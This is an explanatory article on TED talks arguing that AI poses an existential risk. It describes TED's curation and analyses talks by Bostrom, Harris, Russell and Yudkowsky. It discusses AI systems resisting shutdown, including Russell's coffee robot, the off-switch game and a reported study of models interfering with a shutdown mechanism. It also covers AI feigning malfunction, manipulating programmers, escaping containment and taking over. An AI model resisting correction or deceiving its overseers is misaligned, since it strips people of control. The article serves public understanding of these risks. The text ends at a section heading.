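# TED talks and public awareness of existential risk from AI

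## What is TED, and how did AI risk reach its stage?

TED is an American non-profit that holds conferences and publishes short talks from them free online. Its name stands for technology, entertainment and design, the fields its first conference brought together in 1984. The talks now cover almost any subject that a speaker can explain to a general audience in about 18 minutes. Since 2015 they have included several of the best-known popular arguments that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future.

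That case uses three terms with fixed meanings. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild, but a tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be, even if everyone lived. *Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. This is hard because designers must express a goal in a form that a machine can optimise, and that form may leave out much of what they care about. For example, a system that maximises the time people spend on a website can succeed by making them anxious. The website's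 owners can notice this and change the target, but the fear is that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might be capable enough to stop anyone from changing them.

### From a conference to a video library

Richard Saul Wurman and Harry Marks started TED as a conference in 1984. According to TED, the first event lost money despite demonstrations of the compact disc and the e-book, and the founders didn't try again until 1990. From then on, the conference met every year in Monterey, California, and admitted people by invitation only.

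Chris Anderson, a magazine publisher, met Wurman in 2000 to discuss a sale. Jones, in *We’re way past peak TED Talk*, puts the price at $14 million, while LittleSis' *Chris Anderson*, a database entry on his career, puts it at $6 million. The two figures probably refer to different transactions. Anderson's publishing company, Future, owned TED first. In 2001, as he negotiated his exit from the company, his non-profit Sapling Foundation bought TED from Future at a 57 percent markdown, which would bring $14 million down to almost exactly $6 million. The foundation became the TED Foundation in 2019, according to EBSCO's *TED (conference)*.

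On 27 June 2006, TED began posting recordings of talks that conference-goers had paid a good deal to hear. The talks passed a million views by September, 100 million by 2009 and a billion in autumn 2012. Entis (2017), in *TED Goes Corporate*, reported 6.1 billion, and TED (2024) claimed more than 28 billion. View counts measure how many times someone started a video, so they count repeat viewers more than once and include people who left after ten seconds.

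Entis found that a place at the TED conference cost between $8,500 and $17,000 in 2017, and TED says that three in five attendees are senior leaders in their organisations. A speaker on AI risk therefore addresses a room of executives and investors first, and the wider public online some months later. About 40 percent of TED's $66.2 million revenue in 2015 came from corporate sponsors and 35 percent from donations, so ticket sales were not its main source of money.

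Anderson ran TED for about 25 years. In February 2025 he said that he would give the whole organisation away to a suitable successor, and TED (2025) asked the public to suggest one. Some of the proposals were offers to buy TED outright. The board chose Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching charity Khan Academy, and on 15 October TED (2025) announced a divided leadership. Khan joined the board as "Vision Steward", guiding long-term strategy while still running Khan Academy full time. Logan McClure Davda, at TED since 2008, became chief executive and handles daily operations. Anderson kept a seat on the board, responsible for fundraising, community building and what TED called "curatorial support", and planned to hand over formally at the TED2026 conference in Vancouver. He therefore still has some part in choosing speakers, though he no longer heads the organisation. Khan was still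 Vision Steward in October 2026, when TED's *AI is changing how we teach and learn* (2026) named him as the interviewer for a set of talks at the next conference, in San Diego in March 2027.

### How TED makes a talk

Anyone may nominate a speaker, including themselves. TED reviews nominations all year and gives no extra weight to people who are nominated many times. Sponsors cannot buy a guaranteed place. Now and then TED fills places by open competition. For the San Diego talks, which Khan will follow with questions, TED and Google are looking for five teachers who use AI in their work. Choosing speakers is the largest part of what TED calls curation, which also covers the order of the speakers, the length and titles of their talks, the release dates and any questions from the host on stage. *Speakers*, TED's current statement of its approach, says that people can learn from speakers whose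 views they partly reject and that nothing TED publishes is the final word, so an invitation is not an endorsement.

TED covers speakers' travel and accommodation but pays them no fee. Its staff work with them well before the event to shape the talk, and coach them in delivering it. TED strictly limits talks to 18 minutes. Duarte's *11 ways to prepare*, a guide by a presentation company, quotes Anderson's reason: like the length limit on Twitter, the limit forces people who are used to speaking for 45 minutes to decide what they most want to say. Eighteen minutes, or roughly 2,500 words at an ordinary speaking pace, is enough for a surgeon to show a new device. But an argument that runs from present-day software to human extinction has many steps, each with its own objections, and the speaker has to leave most of the objections out.

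Other people don't usually supply them either. The main conference has no parallel sessions, so the whole audience hears every talk, but panels are very rare and debates are occasional. Any challenge tends to come from the host, in a few questions at the end.

TED films the talks and then decides which to publish. It says that it is non-partisan and tries to post talks that "contribute to a productive conversation", which leaves its editors a lot of discretion. Publication can come long after the event. Bostrom (2005) gave *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* in July of that year, and TheTVDB's fan-edited entry *Nick Bostrom* (2025) dates the YouTube release to 16 May 2007. That delay was unusually long because TED had no online library until 2006. But Bostrom (2019), *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 21-minute conversation with Anderson, was released as a podcast on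 19 December, eight months after the April conference. AI changes so quickly that a talk can be out of date after a delay of that length.

After a talk is released, volunteers translate it, working in more than 100 languages between them. In May 2024 TED added versions in which AI software clones the speaker's voice and matches their lip movements to the new language, according to *TED Curator Chris Anderson Seeks New Leadership for the Organization’s Next Chapter* in Success. TED also distributes talks as podcasts, and since 2012 the *TED Radio Hour* has presented ideas from them on American public radio.

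### Main stage, TEDx, TED AI and company events

The "TED" label on a video can mean several things. The *main stage* is the programme of TED's own conferences, where TED's staff and guest curators choose the speakers.

*TEDx* events are local events that volunteers organise under a free licence from TED, choosing their own speakers. TED has offered the licences since 2009 and counts more than 44,000 events so far, in over 200 countries. The consulting firm BCG said that TED has limited control over them. Organisers must, however, make sure that claims about science and health rest on peer-reviewed research, and TED's guidance warns them against speakers who promote their own products or promise cures. Those rules are better suited to a talk on dieting than to one on superintelligence, because the central claims about superintelligence are forecasts that no journal can have verified.

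*TED AI*, a series of conferences on artificial intelligence under the TED name, began in October 2023. IBM Research's *IBM at TED AI Vienna 2025* describes the European conference as a three-day event for business leaders, inventors and thinkers, open only to accepted applicants.

Companies can also pay for their own event through the TED Institute, which TED set up in 2013. (The Khan TED Institute, which Khan Academy announced in *Introducing the Khan TED Institute, a New Approach to Higher Education* (2026), is a separate higher-education venture.) Entis put the price of a one-day conference at $1.5 million or more. TED's team looks for ideas inside the company, coaches the employees who will present them, and hosts and films the day. At TED@IBM in San Francisco in 2016, for example, an IBM materials scientist spoke about carbon nanotubes as the next step in computing, under TED's logo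 and in TED's style. Videos of the talks from these events go on a branded part of TED's website, and TED features the best on its main page.

Anderson told Entis that TED selected speakers the same way as for any other TED event, and that clients could suggest topics and speakers but TED made the final decision. Even if that is true, the speakers are the client's own employees, and an employee is unlikely to argue on stage that the employer's technology is dangerous. A company talk on the promise of AI is therefore weak evidence of what TED's curators think about the subject, as is a TEDx talk on its dangers, which a local volunteer chose.

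### Bratton's criticism and Anderson's reply

The freedom of TEDx organisers led to the best-known attack on TED. In 2013 an organiser in San Diego invited Benjamin Bratton, a visual arts professor at the University of California there, to speak. He replied that he would only give a TED talk about why he disliked TED talks, according to the UCSD Guardian's *UCSD professor Benjamin Bratton criticizes TED talks*, and he gave that talk.

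Bratton began with a story, retold in Berfrois' *Talking TED*, about a friend, an astrophysicist, who presented his research to a possible donor. The donor declined to fund it because he did not feel inspired, and advised the scientist to be more like the popular writer Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton took this as a sign that the style of the talks had begun to decide which research got support. He said that TED stood for "middlebrow megachurch infotainment", a phrase that Truthdig's *TED, Reconsidered* reprinted. He made a more serious charge at the end, in the part that The Singju Post transcribed, where he compared the talks to a harmful placebo. People arrive with interest, energy and outrage, the talk makes them feel that someone is dealing with the problem, and nothing comes of their energy. His example was a 2011 talk on the same San Diego stage by the founder of Invisible Children, a charity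 whose campaign against the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony drew enormous attention and achieved little. He discussed that example in a KPBS radio interview, *UC San Diego Professor Slams TED Talks*.

Anderson replied in the *Guardian* that a talk is neither a book nor a peer-reviewed paper and is not meant to replace them. Its purpose, he wrote, is to "bring news of their significance to a broader audience". Bratton thought this missed the point. He told KPBS that he had nothing against making difficult ideas accessible, and that Anderson had defended popularisation in general as though TED were the only way to do it. He said his complaint was about breadth without depth, not that nobody can solve climate change in fifteen minutes. He compared a programme that jumps from jugglers to chemists to astrophysicists with digging six wells, each a foot deep, and finding no water.

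Bratton seems right that Anderson answered an easier objection. But they also disagree about a question of fact, which is whether people who watch a talk go on to read and do more, or feel that they have done their part. Neither offered more than examples as evidence. Bratton's complaint about lack of depth applies to talks on AI risk, but his complaint about evangelical optimism mostly doesn't, because their speakers rarely leave an audience feeling that all is well.

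### From Bostrom in 2005 to the later talks

Existential risk reached TED before the online library existed. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, spoke about humanity's biggest problems at the first TEDGlobal, a sister conference outside America, held in Oxford from 12 to 15 July 2005. He named three: death, which people have learned to accept because it has always been there; existential risk, which he thought was large and underrated; and the fact that life is usually much less wonderful than it could be. TED presented the talk as an inquiry into whether people might alter human nature to solve such problems, and AI was not its subject.

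A post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, objected to the list. *Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities* argues that existential risk does not belong in the same category as the other two. It compares Bostrom's figure of 56 million deaths a year with the 10³² lives that a one percent reduction in existential risk could save if future generations count. That enormous number comes from people who do not exist yet, and philosophers disagree about how much weight they should have. If one counts only the roughly 6.5 billion people alive in 2005, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 65 million lives. That is about as many as die in fourteen months, so Bostrom's decision to put the two side by side looks reasonable.

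Ten years later Bostrom returned to TED with a talk solely about machine intelligence. The speakers who followed him included Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about alignment since the early 2000s; and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI.

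| Speaker | Talk | Event | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* | TEDGlobal 2005, Oxford | July 2005 |
| Nick Bostrom | *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* | TED2015, Vancouver | March 2015 |
| Sam Harris | *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* | TEDSummit, Banff | June 2016 |
| Stuart Russell | *3 principles for creating safer AI* | TED2017, Vancouver | April 2017 |
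| Max Tegmark | *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* | TED2018, Vancouver | April 2018 |
| Nick Bostrom, with Chris Anderson | *How civilization could destroy itself* | TED2019, Vancouver | April 2019 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* | TED2023, Vancouver | April 2023 |
| Max Tegmark | *How to keep AI under control* | TED AI, San Francisco | October 2023 |
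| Yoshua Bengio | *The catastrophic risks of AI — and a safer path* | TED2025, Vancouver | April 2025 |

None of these talks comes from a TEDx or company event. The ones from 2015 to 2018 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so their speakers had to persuade audiences who had never talked with a capable AI system.

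## What did the talks of 2015 to 2017 argue?

Bostrom asked his audience to think about chimpanzees, Harris about ants and Russell about gorillas. The fate of these animals depends mostly on what a cleverer species wants, and that species can ruin them without hating them. The speakers drew different lessons. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve a technical problem in advance, Harris mainly wanted people to feel more alarmed, and Russell proposed a different way of building machines.

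### Bostrom: right values from the start

According to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom's argument went roughly like this:

1. Physics allows machines that think far better than human brains.
2. Once AI reaches the human level, it will probably pass it quickly.
3. An AI far beyond that level could shape the future to suit its goals.
4. High intelligence does not guarantee goals that people would find worthwhile.
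5. People cannot count on confining such an AI or switching it off.
6. Therefore its goals must match human values before it becomes that powerful.

Bostrom compared brains with computer hardware to argue that machines could outthink people. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. The comparison suggests that biology doesn't set the upper limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show how to build a smarter machine. Bostrom said that nobody knew when that would happen.

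Bostrom's boldest claim was that AI would pass quickly through the human range. He drew intelligence as a line that runs from zero past a mouse and a chimpanzee to the village idiot, with the physicist Ed Witten almost next to the idiot. Most people, he said, picture a much shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein or Witten at the other. On his account, AI might need decades of hard work to reach the village idiot's level and then overtake Witten "a few moments later". One mechanism for this is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI ability when AI systems improve AI systems.

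Bostrom's evidence was Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols. Kanzi's brain and Witten's are built on much the same plan, and the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor are too few for evolution to have added complicated new machinery, so fairly small changes must explain the difference in intelligence. This is a good reason to think the human range is narrow, but a weaker reason to think AI will cross it fast, since engineers may find those small changes very hard to discover. A single line of intelligence also fits the history of AI badly, because progress has been uneven across tasks. AI advanced so quickly in mathematics in 2026 that the podcaster Patel (2026) compared it to an avalanche in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Yet in the same month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil said he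 expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only in 2027.

Bostrom treated intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards a goal, whatever the goal is. He illustrated the danger with what he called cartoon examples. A weak AI with the goal of making people smile tells jokes, but a superintelligent one might take control of the world and fix electrodes to people's faces to produce more smiles. An AI with a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the planet into a computer, and would have a reason to stop people from interfering. Such a clever system would know that nobody meant electrodes, but it can know what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it, just as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and help a client to avoid it.

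Bostrom doubted that people could simply switch the machine off. He said they might depend on it too much, as they do on the internet, and that an intelligent opponent would plan ahead. He added that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to stop humans but never managed it. He also doubted that a sealed computer would contain the AI, because human hackers already find bugs in secure software and talk employees out of their passwords. The AI could also pretend to malfunction, then manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it. These arguments support his claim that nobody should be confident of keeping control, but not his stronger prediction that the AI will get out "sooner or later".

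An early online commenter thought that Bostrom had missed a more important argument against relying on a box to contain AI. Even if one team built a perfect box, terrorists or careless rivals could release an AI of their own, so somebody would still have to work out how to give AI good values first. Another reader answered that this was an extra reason to care about values, not a better one, since boxing a superintelligence would be unsafe even if only one team in the world could build it. That seems right, but the commenter had noticed a gap in the talk. Bostrom mentioned competition only near the end, when he warned that somebody might build superintelligence before anyone had made it safe.

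He was nevertheless "fairly optimistic". Programmers wouldn't need to write out human values in code, he said, because an AI could use its intelligence to learn them. They would only need to build it to act on what it learned, though that is the hard part.

### Harris: three assumptions and a very fast machine

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris argued that people will eventually build machines smarter than themselves if three assumptions are true: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. Harris told doubters that they had to reject one of these assumptions, and said the rate of progress doesn't matter because "any progress is enough".

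As stated, that last step is wrong. Progress can continue forever without reaching a given point, like a runner who covers half the remaining distance every minute. Human brains prove that matter can reach the human level, but not that any particular method of building AI will. Harris also said that only a catastrophe such as nuclear war could stop progress, which overlooks the possibility that people could decide to stop. Forecasters who share the fear of superintelligence have since called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Governments may well fail to agree on one, but Harris assumed they would fail when he said there was "no brake to pull".

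The three assumptions also don't imply danger, so Harris argued for it with an analogy to ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step over them, but they destroy a colony without a thought when they want to put up a building. Machines much more competent than people could do the same to us after "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours. The analogy explains why indifference is enough to kill, but it gives no reason to expect indifference, because people will design the machines and ants did not design people. Bostrom's argument about literal goals is better on this point because it describes how designers could go wrong.

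The most memorable part of Harris's talk is his calculation of how fast an AI could work. He said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so an AI no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,000 years, so the arithmetic is sound. On the same assumption, he said, a six-month lead over a competitor would amount to a lead of 500,000 years.

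The assumption is flawed. A computer whose transistors switch a million times faster than neurons does not necessarily think a million times faster, because one step of thought may take an enormous number of switches. Research also involves a lot of waiting, since cells have to grow, new AI models have to finish training, and researchers have to wait five years to measure five-year survival. If waiting takes up one percent of a project, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 100 times faster.

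Measured gains are much smaller still. Lifland and colleagues used an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, to estimate that AI had made AI progress at the company about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They found even this alarming. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by then was under 4 percent in the most aggressive version of their model. An intelligence explosion could begin with a modest acceleration that feeds on itself, so Harris's argument didn't require a millionfold speed-up.

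Harris was more careful about timing. Some researchers had said superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, and one compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris replied that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely, so a distant date is not reassuring on its own. He borrowed an analogy from Russell, saying that if aliens announced they would arrive in 50 years, people would not simply count down the months. He admitted he had no solution, but suggested something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and align the machines.

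### Russell: a machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, offered the start of a solution. He began with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot would disable its off switch, because it "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead. Russell added that it might also taser the other customers in Starbucks.

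*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents Elliott Thornley's more formal version of this argument. In his version, an agent has consistent preferences and cares only about outcomes, not about whether someone has tampered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and reliably cause shutdown if it prefers what happens when it is turned off. It will leave the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two.

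Russell wanted to replace the fixed goal with three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It does not know at first what they are. It learns about them by observing the choices people make.

The mathematics comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper Russell had co-written at Berkeley the year before. In it, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot knows only these odds, but the human knows the true value.

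| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does best by keeping its off switch, because the human will use it only when the action would do harm. Deferring to the human beats the next best choice by 6, the expected harm that the human prevents (0.3 × 20).

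That gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9. If it is certain, both are worth 10, so any human error makes acting alone the better choice. With a human who makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, deferring is still worth 5.7 in the original example, compared with 1 for acting alone. But for the robot that is 99 percent sure, the same error rate reduces the value of deferring to about 8.9, less than the 9.7 it gets by acting alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result for humans with limited rationality, proving that a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch working.

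Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because then it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that in their model, the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If there were another source, a robot might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

Five months after the talk, Carey (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that the robot's uncertainty helps only if it covers the mistake its designers actually made. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider theory behind the game.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. The robot is still uncertain,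 but it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1. Nothing the human says can change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the human can gain from the others.

Carey then tried a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does anything else. This is worth 0.9 on average, because a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one does no damage.

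Anderson had asked Russell on stage about this rule, a single law that makes the robot comply whenever a human tries to switch it off. Russell said it would be "a terrible idea", because nobody wants a five-year-old to be able to switch off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. That is a good reason to limit who can use the switch, but not to let the robot judge whether to obey a trained operator. A hard-coded rule isn't enough either. Carey showed that a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the button works if it can. He recommended putting a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, inside a system with no incentive to remove it, but did not have a design for one.

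Russell told the audience that people are "provably better off" with a machine of this kind. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the machine has a correct model of how human choices reveal human preferences, and an off switch is needed mostly for cases where an assumption like this fails. He acknowledged other difficulties, including that people behave badly and that billions of them have conflicting wishes. A robot that weighs everyone's needs equally might leave its hungry owner without dinner and go to help people in South Sudan.

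### Booch: why not to worry

Booch argued the opposite in *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a 2016 talk at TED@IBM, the kind of event that companies pay for. He was a chief scientist at IBM Research and was helping to design an AI for a NASA mission to Mars. He wanted something like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "without the homicidal tendencies".

Booch summarised Bostrom's argument as a fear that AI will develop an insatiable thirst for information and eventually discover goals contrary to human needs. Bostrom did not claim this in his TED talk, and in his examples people gave the machine the dangerous goal. Some of what Booch said is still relevant to Bostrom's actual argument.

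His best point was that engineers now teach such systems instead of programming them, and pass on their values in the process. He argued that an AI that learns the law also learns the mercy and justice in it. This point has held up fairly well. Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in their debate for Patel, discussed how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice". Bostrom gave the best reply, which is that an AI's values have to hold in completely new situations as well as in familiar ones, where people can easily check its behaviour. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, told Patel (2026), in *We could be 12 months away from AIs*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

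Booch also said a lone criminal could never afford to train such a system. That is probably still true, but someone who stole a system would not need to train one. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an advanced AI, and maybe the finished model. In any case, Bostrom and Russell worried mostly about well-funded developers making a mistake.

Booch also argued that knowledge alone would not make a superintelligence a threat to the world. It would need "dominion over all of our world", and he said nobody is building an AI that controls the weather. But an AI can act through people it persuades or deceives, and people hand over control when it is convenient. Booch's own project is an example. A signal takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, so he planned to put mission control inside the spacecraft. Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely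 inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Booch also said that an AI would have to compete with human economies for resources, but this is reassuring only if humans would win that competition.

"We can always unplug them," he said, and the audience laughed. That was true in 2016, but it is harder to unplug a system that can foresee this and act to prevent it, and there is now some evidence on this. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave leading AI models a task in a setting with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and that some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish. This does not prove that the models wanted to survive, but Russell's coffee robot illustrates that a system can resist shutdown without any such desire.

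Finally, Booch called the worry "a dangerous distraction" from nearer problems, such as what happens to society when it needs less human labour. People can work on both, though money and attention are limited. His priorities would make sense if superintelligence were a century away.

### Bostrom's date and the forecasts of 2026

Bostrom told his audience that experts saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. The figures came from a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller, described in Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, and only 31 percent of those they approached replied, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The survey asked about an AI that could carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. In the talk, Bostrom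 said "almost any job", which is a harder standard to meet. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, gave 2040 or 2050 as the date for superintelligence, which Bostrom had not said.

Later surveys gave both earlier and later dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found a later date, perhaps because it used a stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date was 13 years earlier than the median in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which also follows the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasts made in 2026 include those of an expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and those of individual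 forecasters.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four expert groups (AI Impacts) | 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2016 | "High-level machine intelligence" | 2057 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than people | 2047 |
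| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AI passes four tests, including robotics | 2033 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | About 2028 (35–65 percent before then) |
| Erdil (Patel) | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

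The expert panel's date of 2050 appears consistent with Bostrom's range, though the definitions differ too much for a strict comparison. There are also reasons to distrust the panel's date. The same experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had expected too little progress, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had done worse. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

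Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Christiano gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down. Erdil, who took the more cautious side in the debate with Kokotajlo, gave only about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. But even his median date for full automation, 2040, is at the early end of the range Bostrom gave in 2015. Bostrom's range now looks more likely to be too late than too early, and the long wait that would justify Booch's priorities looks unlikely.

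## How has TED chosen and framed its AI speakers since 2023?

TED2023 opened in Vancouver on 17 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. According to Axios' *Postcard from an AI-centric TED*, the conference began with an AI-infused opera, and the head of a deepfake company spoke live on stage in Anderson's voice, then appeared on screen with Anderson's face. The next morning, TED devoted a whole session to AI.

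### The session of 18 April 2023

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke first. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) describes how he asked ChatGPT to suggest a meal, then had it produce a picture of the dish and a tweet about it. He also gave it a spreadsheet of more than 167,000 AI papers to analyse.

Anderson told Brockman that it was amazing but really scary. New abilities emerge as these systems grow, he said, so why wasn't there "just a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging"? MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* reports Brockman's answer that OpenAI had to learn by letting the public use its systems. The company had feared that people would mostly use them to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common abuse turned out to be Viagra spam. This partly supports Brockman, since OpenAI found its mistake only by releasing the product, but it also shows developers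 failing to foresee what would happen, which was Anderson's worry.

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called AI systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports her view that bigger models alone would not fix this, which she compared to trying to reach the moon by making the tallest building an inch taller at a time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spoke next. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), he warned about machines that produce misinformation and called for a global non-profit body to regulate AI.

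Yudkowsky spoke fourth. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, then argued that America and its allies must adopt military AI faster than their adversaries, and compared AI with the atomic bomb. Sal Khan, who did not yet have a role at TED, spoke last and presented a tutoring program, built by Khan Academy with OpenAI, that could chat with pupils as the fictional character Jay Gatsby.

The audience heard one speaker argue for stopping AI development worldwide and the next argue for winning an arms race, and neither had to answer the other. The session also began and ended with OpenAI's technology. Axios noted that the speakers said less about jobs, or about whether AI would mostly benefit people who are already rich and powerful.

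### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Accounts differ on how much notice TED gave Yudkowsky. An investor who attended wrote in VC Cafe (2023) that TED invited Yudkowsky a week before the conference, while Anderson told the audience it was days before. Yudkowsky said on stage that he had heard "on Friday" that he was needed, which would be four days before he spoke. His account is the most specific, and an earlier informal approach might explain the investor's. Anderson said he wanted a more urgent voice in the discussion. TED usually works with speakers well in advance, but Yudkowsky had no slides and read his talk from his phone.

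Yudkowsky (2023) began *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* by saying that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, because developers adjust enormous tables of numbers until the results improve. He guessed that an AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two" breakthroughs away, each as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT. Ignorance alone is a reason to be uncertain rather than to expect disaster, so he needed other arguments to support his conclusion.

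Yudkowsky's second point was that there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, and no engineering plan detailed enough for him to criticise. Russell had offered principles from the same stage in 2017, but they were a long way from a working design. Yudkowsky was right about this, and Christiano's doubts about every current approach suggest that he still is. A lack of agreement about how to succeed doesn't prove that people will fail, but an engineer who faced the same lack of agreement about a bridge would not open it.

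The most important step in Yudkowsky's argument was that the first attempt that really matters has to succeed. Developers train AI by rewarding answers that people approve of, and he argued that this won't produce good values that last once the AI is smarter than its trainers. Scientists normally fix such problems by failing and trying again. With a superintelligence, he said, "we do not get to learn from our mistakes", because everyone would be dead. A method that works nine times out of ten is fine for a chatbot that developers can patch, but with a superintelligence it would mean a one in ten chance of extinction.

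Yudkowsky and Brockman disagreed most about whether lessons from weaker AI systems would apply to stronger ones. Brockman's approach depends on learning from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky thought those lessons might not carry over, because an AI capable of killing everyone would differ in important ways from any AI that wasn't. Who is right probably depends on how gradual the change is. If AI systems start to deceive people while they are still too weak to do much damage, developers will be able to study the deception. If the systems become good at hiding it before anyone notices, Brockman's method will falsely reassure developers.

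Yudkowsky declined to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. He said he couldn't predict how a listener would lose to Stockfish, a top chess program, but he could predict who would win. The analogy shows that being unable to describe an attack is no reason to think it won't happen. But chess players start with equal forces, and a decent club player would beat Stockfish if the program started without its queen and both rooks. An AI starts without hands, factories or soldiers, so the outcome depends heavily on how easily it could get control of them.

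When Anderson asked about this, Yudkowsky replied that people in the 11th century could have built an air conditioner from a good enough design and still been surprised by the cold air, because they didn't know the physics. Similarly, a superintelligence might use laws of nature that we don't know. He also suggested a virus that makes people easier to persuade. He might have convinced more people with a more ordinary example, such as an AI that earns money online and pays people to do physical work.

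Anderson then asked why an AI would want to harm anyone, given that it has no envy or anger. Yudkowsky said that almost any goal that is never fully satisfied gives an AI a reason to use more and more material. An AI with such a goal might kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival. This argument is a more general version of Bostrom's example of the planet-sized computer. The argument works only if training produces at least one open-ended goal, and Yudkowsky did not have time to show that it would.

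### A halt backed by force

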